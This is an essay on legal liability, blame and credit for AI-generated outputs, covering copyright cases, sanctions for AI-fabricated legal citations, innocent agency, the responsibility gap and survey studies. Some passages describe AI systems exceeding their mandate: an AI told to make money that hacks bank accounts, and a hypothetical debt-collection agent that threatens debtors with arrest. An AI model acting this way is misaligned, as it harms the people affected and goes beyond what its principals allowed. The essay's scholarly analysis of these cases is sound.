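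The court held that Cablevision's customers would be making the copies. It compared Cablevision to a shop that lets people use its photocopiers. It distinguished this from a shop where an employee makes copies on request, because the employee decides to operate the machine, whereas an automatic system only carries out the customer's command. Cablevision chose which channels to carry, but not the programmes on them. The judges left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else had made it.

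Cablevision's customers counted as copiers simply because they selected a programme, even though they could not steer how it looked. In the Munich case, however, starting the process was not enough to make the user a copier.

Providers have applied the rule to prompts. When music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics that its model Claude had produced, the company argued in 2024 that the publishers had caused those outputs with their own prompts, so the volitional conduct was theirs. Disney and Universal took the opposite view when they sued Midjourney in 2025, calling it a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. In this comparison, users press the button, but the company has decided what the machine contains.

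Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar distinction in his 2014 dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*. He wrote that a photocopier and a video-on-demand service both respond automatically to customers, but the video service chooses the content.

A generative model partly resembles each of them, because the provider chooses the training data, usually in bulk, and the user's request affects the output. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the lyrics of "Atemlos" has selected a work as precisely as Cablevision's customers did, so an American court might decide the GEMA case differently. The court would have less reason to blame a user who asks for a heron and receives a near-copy of a print they have never heard of, because that user didn't select the print.

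LG München I thought that Suno would also be a direct infringer under American law, because of its "material contribution" to the outputs. That is doubtful, because American courts normally use the phrase for contributory infringement, which means helping someone else to infringe. The difference matters because the US Supreme Court limited contributory liability for internet service providers in 2026, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026). If courts decide that users make the copies, and extend that limit to AI companies, rights holders may be able to sue only the users.

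### Signing without checking

Lawyers can be liable for AI-written documents they file even if they did not steer the AI. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*. One of them had drafted a motion and asked his firm's AI tool to add supporting cases. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motion did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and withdrew his permission to appear in the case. The other two lawyers had not used the tool, but their signatures were also on the motion, and the judge fined them $1,000 each.

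The two lawyers' duty to check their motion came from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that the law supports the filing's arguments. They can't delegate this duty to a colleague or a program. The two lawyers broke the rule by signing the motion without checking it.

Lawyers can be sanctioned for fabricated citations even when they had creative control over the brief. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had drafted the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and checked the result for errors with other AI programs. He had a good claim to be the brief's author, but he hadn't read the final version before filing it. The court held that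 lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they submit, wherever it comes from.

The larger fine in Wyoming suggests that a person's part in producing an error can affect the penalty. But both courts held the lawyers liable without needing to ask whether the prompts were simple or provoking. A company that sells unreliable legal software may separately owe its customers damages, depending on what it promised them and how carefully it built the product.

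### Acting through someone who cannot be guilty

Criminal law has an old rule, called innocent agency, for people who commit crimes through others. If someone with the state of mind a crime requires gets an innocent person to carry it out, the law treats the first person as the one who committed it. The innocent person may be a young child or an adult who doesn't know what is going on.

In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother wanted to kill her baby. She gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old child found it there and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although the poison had reached the baby in a way she hadn't planned.

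An AI system can't be guilty of a crime, so it seems to fit the role of the innocent agent, as the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed in 2010. If a user tells an AI agent to send forged bills to pensioners, the user is guilty of fraud even if the system chose the wording and the recipients. As in *Michael*, the person behind the crime doesn't need to control the details if they intended the result.

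However, a prosecutor would hardly need the doctrine to convict this user. Courts developed it because another person's decision can break the causal link between a defendant and a harm. The law doesn't regard a chatbot as a person, any more than it does a letter bomb, so that difficulty doesn't arise. The prosecutor could simply argue that the user committed fraud with a computer.

The doctrine of innocent agency also doesn't help when a system does something its user never wanted, because it cannot supply an intention the user lacked. Suppose the user tells the system to collect genuine debts, and it threatens the debtors with arrest. If nobody at the provider intended the threats either, there may be no one to convict of an offence that requires intention, although someone may still be guilty of recklessness or have to pay damages. Steering matters here mainly as evidence of what the user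 wanted, for example if a log shows that they rejected ten polite letters and asked each time for a more frightening one.

The user could be the innocent agent. If a provider secretly designed its system to put fraudulent payment links into business letters, the provider would be committing fraud through the users who sent the letters.

Some offences also can't be committed through someone else. In *Thornton v Mitchell*, an English case from 1940, a bus driver who couldn't see behind him reversed on his conductor's signals and hit two pedestrians. The driver was not guilty of careless driving, because he had reasonably relied on the signals. The conductor had directed the bus much as a user directs an AI system, but he could not be guilty of careless driving because the offence applied only to the person at the wheel. He also could not be guilty of helping the driver commit the offence, because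 the driver hadn't committed it. If lawmakers want such offences to cover people who instruct machines, they may have to say so.

### When nobody can separate the contributions

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that the law's usual methods fail when nobody can tell what came from the person and what came from the machine. The paper argues that newer AI agents make this common because they behave partly at random, change course as the user interacts with them and adapt to new contexts.

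Their main example is an agent that researches a question and writes a report. The user sets the purpose, while the agent decides which sources to trust and how to organise the findings. If someone asks for a report on climate policy, the agent might shift its focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to a warmer climate. After the user responds to that change and the agent responds in turn, it may be impossible to say whose idea a given passage was.

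Mukherjee and Chang propose a principle of "functional equivalence". When human and machine contributions can't be separated despite reasonable record-keeping, the law should treat them as equivalent in allocating rights and responsibility. They offer this as a practical default and don't suggest that machines have the same moral standing as people. The person who orchestrated the work would own the copyright. For harm, strict liability or no-fault schemes for companies and particular industries would replace the search for whoever caused it.

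The proposal would change little for someone who prompts an ordinary image generator. Mukherjee and Chang think the roles remain clear in that case, since the person writes prompts and chooses among the pictures the system makes. The proposal would matter more for a poster that an agent and its user had planned, drafted and corrected together.

They argue that only functional equivalence can make the law workable in such cases. The most serious objection is that courts already assign rights and responsibility without separating everyone's contributions. A person who claims copyright normally has to prove what they created, and loses if they can't. When several people cause a single injury and the harm can't be divided among them, a court can often hold each of them liable for all of it and leave them to settle their shares. The Wyoming judge, for example, did not need to know which sentences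 of the motion came from the software.

The burden of proof also gives users a better reason to keep records than functional equivalence does. Under functional equivalence, a user whose agent did nearly everything might be better off with a confusing history than a clear one. Requiring reasonable records limits this problem, but courts would then have to decide what records a user should have kept, which brings back some of the work the proposal is supposed to save.

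Mukherjee and Chang could answer that existing rules leave valuable works without an owner and make people take the blame for systems they barely control. The second problem is a good reason to consider no-fault schemes, under which companies that profit from AI agents would pay for some of the harm. But that reason would hold even if a perfect log showed exactly what the agent had done. Functional equivalence would also give the copyright to the user but can make a company pay for harm, so the allocation must rest on some other principle.

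## Can a user deserve blame for an output but no credit?

The two Wyoming lawyers who signed a motion without checking it were at fault for its invented cases. If the cases had been real, nobody would have praised the lawyers for finding them. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who use language models are often in this position.

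The argument that a user can deserve blame for an output but little credit has two main premises. A person can be to blame for a bad outcome they didn't intend if they were reckless or negligent. A person deserves credit for a good outcome only if they put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice. Generative AI lets people produce good text with very little of these, but it doesn't stop them from being careless. A student who has ChatGPT write an exam paper therefore earns little credit if the paper is good, while someone who publishes generated text full of harmful errors can earn plenty of blame, however little work the text took.

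Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this imbalance between credit and blame to cause "achievement gaps" at work. An analyst who used to write reports might supervise a system that writes them. The firm gets good reports, but the analyst can claim few of them as achievements and is still blamed for the bad ones.

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) concludes that relying on AI increases a person's potential blame and reduces their potential praise. Its argument implies only that the standard for blame stays the same. Still, someone who publishes fifty generated articles in the time it once took to write one has fifty chances to miss a mistake, so their potential blame may well increase.

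### Testing the premises

The premise about blame is sound, but carelessness is blameworthy only when a person owes somebody care. A user who carelessly generates an ugly heron for their own bedroom wall has wronged nobody. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) adapts a psychological model of blame for a study of mock jurors. In that model, blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether the person had an obligation to prevent it and was able to.

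The premise about credit is less secure. *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, an essay on moral character, observes that people who do a good thing too easily seem to deserve little credit for choosing it. But people also admire someone who returns a lost wallet without being tempted to keep it, and the essay concludes that neither attitude is wholly correct. Talent often makes things easy too. An expert who sees at a glance which of five generated proofs is sound makes almost no effort, but the choice draws on years of learning.

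Effort also isn't enough to earn credit. Ines and Marek both used forty prompts to make their posters, but Ines deserves more credit because her reasons shaped the picture. A person seems to earn credit for a good outcome to the extent that it results from something good in what they did, such as judgement, skill or care. Many users can meet that standard, so the asymmetry between blame and credit would apply only to people who contribute little.

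The asymmetry between blame and credit may not be deep, because both depend on how well the person behaved. People owe it to others not to spread damaging falsehoods, so a careless publisher fails in a duty. Nobody has a duty to produce a beautiful picture of a heron, but getting one by luck isn't an achievement. A careless publisher whose text happens to be accurate has the same fault as one whose text is false, though the fault did no harm. A publisher who checks thoroughly deserves some credit for checking, and may deserve no blame for an error that no reasonable check would have caught.

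On this reading, the pattern is older than AI. Someone who handed out leaflets without reading them was to blame if the leaflets were libellous, but deserved no praise if they were well written. AI now lets people produce professional-looking leaflets with as little thought as it takes to hand them out.

### An asymmetry in the other direction

In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Susan Wolf (1980) argued that blame is harder to deserve than praise. She was asking whether people can be responsible if their character and circumstances determine what they do. She held that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can deserve praise even if they could not have done anything else, but someone who does wrong deserves blame only if they could have done otherwise.

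In *Freedom and Reason*, Allen illustrates the first half with a generous person who has learned from other people's kindness that generosity is good in itself. She could no more be mean than tell a lie, and it would be absurd to praise her less for that. It would be different if she gave only to please her mother. The second half covers people whose deprived upbringing has left them unable to care about others' welfare. If they really could not have acted better, Wolf would not blame them.

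Allen objects that wrongdoing then starts to look like an accident. If a malicious thought pops into someone's head, unconnected to anything they were thinking, and causes a wicked deed, the lack of a determining cause makes the person seem less in control. Wolf was aware of this difficulty. Cases about AI rarely depend on solving it, because they require only that the person had a fair opportunity to avoid the harm, which is a modest version of her condition.

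Wolf was writing about what people must be capable of, whereas Porsdam Mann and colleagues are writing about what they must contribute, so both can be right. If a journalist's employer uses a system that posts generated stories under her name, without showing them to her first or letting her remove them, then by Wolf's condition she isn't to blame for a false one. A colleague who is too conscientious ever to publish an unchecked accusation deserves praise for his checking, even though, given his character, he couldn't have skipped it. But he doesn't deserve praise for the system's elegant sentences, because his conscientiousness contributed nothing to them.

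### When nobody seems to be in control

If blame requires control, some harmful outputs may leave nobody to blame. Matthias made the original argument, about machines that learn, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Following Fischer and Ravizza, he held that people are responsible only for what they suitably control, and he argued that a machine's operating manual normally transfers that control to the user. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, they are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

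A learning machine doesn't come with such a manual, because it changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that can adjust how it walks. It learns that galloping saves its battery, starts to gallop around the apartment and injures a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. Matthias concluded that society would have to find a way to deal with such gaps, because it was unlikely to give up the machines.

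He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but the argument fits blame better than legal liability, since the law can make someone pay for harm they didn't control. It also applies to image generators, even ones that don't learn from their users, because neither the organiser of the jazz evening nor the engineers who trained the model could predict the heron's neck.

The usual reply is that people control whether to use an unpredictable system. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but they can still be to blame for the bite. Parents who know that the robot experiments with its gait, and leave it alone with a toddler, have taken a risk they could have avoided. We use the same reasoning when we trace a crash back to the driver's decision to drink.

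Matthias partly anticipated this reply in a footnote. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers, but called this "a different point". He was right, since being to blame for a risk isn't the same as causing the harm on purpose. But if the dog injures a child, its owner is responsible for the injury, not only for opening the gate.

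The reply fails when the user had no good reason to expect the danger. An organiser who has never heard that image models can produce near-copies may still be careless, because the problem is well known. They wouldn't be careless if a provider had secretly changed its model the night before to draw the faces of real people. The reply also doesn't extend from one known risk to every other harm the tool might cause. By using a generator they know often draws extra legs, a user accepts the risk of a silly poster, but not the risk that the picture will expose a stranger's private medical scan.

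A person may also know the risk and be right to take it. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms. A healthy patient who is told she has cancer is harmed, but a clinic that explained the program's limits and had no better option may have done nothing wrong. If so, no one is to blame for the harm, though the clinic still owes her an explanation and a public fund could compensate her.

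Finally, the reply fails for people who had no real choice about using the system, such as the journalist whose employer posts stories under her name. Her employer may be to blame instead. Several people can also share the blame, so there may be too many people to blame for an unpredictable output rather than too few.

Most prompted pictures leave a smaller responsibility gap than the robot pet does. The robot runs into the child before anyone can check what it is about to do, but a picture harms almost nobody until someone publishes it. The user can inspect it first, although they won't notice a resemblance to a print they have never seen. If an AI agent posts its own pictures, the user can't inspect them first, and most of the blame then has to be for the user's decision to let it post.

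Having no one to credit for an output is usually less serious than having no one to blame. If a beautiful picture of a heron comes mostly from a model, nobody has to be praised for it, although the artists whose work trained the model might say they should be. But when a generated picture ruins someone's reputation, that person has a right to ask why it happened.

### How people assign credit and blame

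In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people judged good and bad side effects differently. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a programme to raise profits. In one version, the chairman hears that the programme will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care about that. Of the people who read this version, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, but only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. People also gave much more blame for the bad side effect than praise for the good one.

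The chairman's indifference may explain why it is reasonable to blame him for the harm but give him no credit for the benefit. People ought to care about the harm they do, and not caring about a benefit is hardly a merit. It is less obvious that people should also call the harm intentional and the benefit unintentional. They would probably judge a user who says "I don't care who the face looks like, I just want clicks" in the same way.

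In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) asked 602 people about someone who writes a short novel with a low, medium or high degree of help from either a human or an AI assistant. The amount of help affected how far participants regarded the writer as the novel's author and creator and as responsible for it. Whether the helper was a human or an AI made no difference to these ratings.

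That result supports the view that a patron isn't the painter because the patron didn't decide how the picture looks, not because the painter is an agent. Participants did, however, give human assistants more authorship and responsibility than AI assistants that had done the same work. So a writer loses as much authorship and responsibility by using an AI as by using a ghostwriter, but the AI is given less of them than the ghostwriter would be, which is roughly an achievement gap. The study doesn't test the credit-blame asymmetry, because the novel did nobody any particular good or harm.

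Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues did test it in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore in 2023. Each participant read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin either wrote the post by hand using information from the internet, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with one fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much of the credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those for the post written by hand.

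| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

*Statistically significant difference.

Using the standard model reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but didn't significantly reduce the blame in any of them. In Britain, using AI increased the blame. Singapore isn't in the table because a programming error spoiled its handwritten condition, but participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one. In China, credit didn't differ significantly between the two models.

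These results fit the predicted asymmetry well. Robin also received more blame than credit in every condition, including the handwritten one. But Earp and colleagues warn that people rated blame and credit on different scales, so comparing the raw numbers is questionable. Only about 75 people read each version in Britain and the United States, so the study could have missed small effects on blame.

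Some participants wrote in their comments that Robin had put in too little effort or creativity to deserve credit for the standard model's post. An American participant wrote about blame, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

Whether Robin deserves the extra credit for the personalised model is debatable. Writing the old articles took work, but generating and skimming the new post took no more than it would have without personalisation. Robin deserves credit for the useful advice if it came from those articles, but only for the style if the model took just Robin's turns of phrase from them and found the advice elsewhere. The vignette didn't give the source of the advice, and participants seem to have assumed it was Robin's articles.

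People blame the user less when the AI chose the harmful means. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. Unlike Robin, this user hadn't looked at any of the AI's work before it did harm. But 45 is a lot for someone with an innocent goal, and participants may have thought the user should have set limits.

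Blaming the AI doesn't always reduce the blame on the people around it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator bears too much of the responsibility for a system's failure. A user whose name is on a picture is easy to blame in this way, even when the provider could have prevented the harm with less effort or expense.

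### What surveys can show about desert

Answers about authorship can also depend on who is asked. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) ran a competition with 432 people. Some made pictures with an AI model and others judged them, and the ten best pictures earned rewards. Participants thought making AI art took creativity and effort but not necessarily skill. They were most likely to name the user and the artists whose work was in the training data as authors, and less likely to name the model or the company that developed it.

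People who made pictures judged their own much more favourably when real prize money was at stake. Yet they were less likely than the evaluators to call the user the author. Lima and colleagues suggest that the picture-makers may have realised that authorship can bring liability as well as benefits. The picture-makers may also have known how little of the picture they had decided.

How a survey describes an AI system can also change people's answers. In 2020 Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied reactions to a portrait made with AI that had sold at Christie's in 2018 for $432,500. When they described such a system as an agent instead of a tool, people assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who developed it. But the description doesn't change what the artist did, so it shouldn't by itself change how much credit or blame the artist deserves.

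Surveys are good evidence of how AI use is likely to affect a user's reputation. In a study of 261 readers, *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that people who learned that AI had helped write a text thought the writer less competent, trustworthy, caring and likeable, especially in personal messages. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want authors to disclose substantial AI use, and they attached a brainstorming document produced by ChatGPT to their own paper. Readers need such disclosures to give credit fairly, but honest users may lose more than the credit they didn't deserve.

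Surveys can also test claims about what most people think, which philosophers often use as premises. But surveys can't settle what anyone deserves, because most people could be wrong, and a person doesn't become less blameworthy because a majority has come to tolerate what they did. Lima and colleagues have a better case for consulting public opinion about copyright, since a democratic legislature has reason to consider what people will accept as fair.

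### One set of prompts, two pictures

Nora wants a realistic photograph of a mayor at a fish market before dawn, taking an envelope from a trader. She enters ten prompts into an image generator, each a rewording of the one before. The final picture shows an invented man turning away, with the envelope as the only bright thing in the frame. She submits it to a competition that allows AI, and it wins first prize.

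The next day Nora enters the same ten prompts and gets new pictures from new seeds. In the last one, the man has the face of the mayor of a neighbouring town, who has never taken a bribe. She posts it with the caption "How things get done round here", and people believe it.

Both pictures show a mayor, a market and an envelope, so those features probably came from her prompts. But the envelope is bright only in the first picture, and the mayor has the real mayor's face only in the second. She therefore had about as little control over the bright envelope that impressed the judges and won the prize as over the likeness that did the damage.

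Nora deserves modest credit for the first picture because she thought of the scene and recognised a good picture when she saw one. She is entitled to the prize because she followed the rules, but she doesn't deserve the admiration due to a photographer who had arranged that light. She would deserve more of that admiration if she had darkened the rest of the market, one revision at a time, until only the envelope stood out.

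How much she is to blame for the second picture depends on what she knew and what she should have checked. If she recognised the mayor, she is seriously to blame, even though she never asked for his face, because she knowingly told the public something false and damaging about him. If she didn't recognise him, she is less to blame, but she was still careless to post a realistic picture of a local politician taking a bribe, with that caption and no label saying it was generated. Either way, she earns no credit for how convincing the fake looks.

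Her answer would be much better if the face had belonged to a mayor on another continent, she had labelled the picture as generated, and an image search had found no match. She would then deserve no blame for posting it. She would still have to respond to the mayor's complaint, and she would deserve blame if she refused to take the picture down.

Suppose instead that she had published both pictures without looking at them. She would have been equally careless each time and would deserve the same criticism, although she would owe someone an apology only for the second picture. If she had looked, noticed the mayor's face and deleted the picture, she would deserve no blame, and a little credit for looking.
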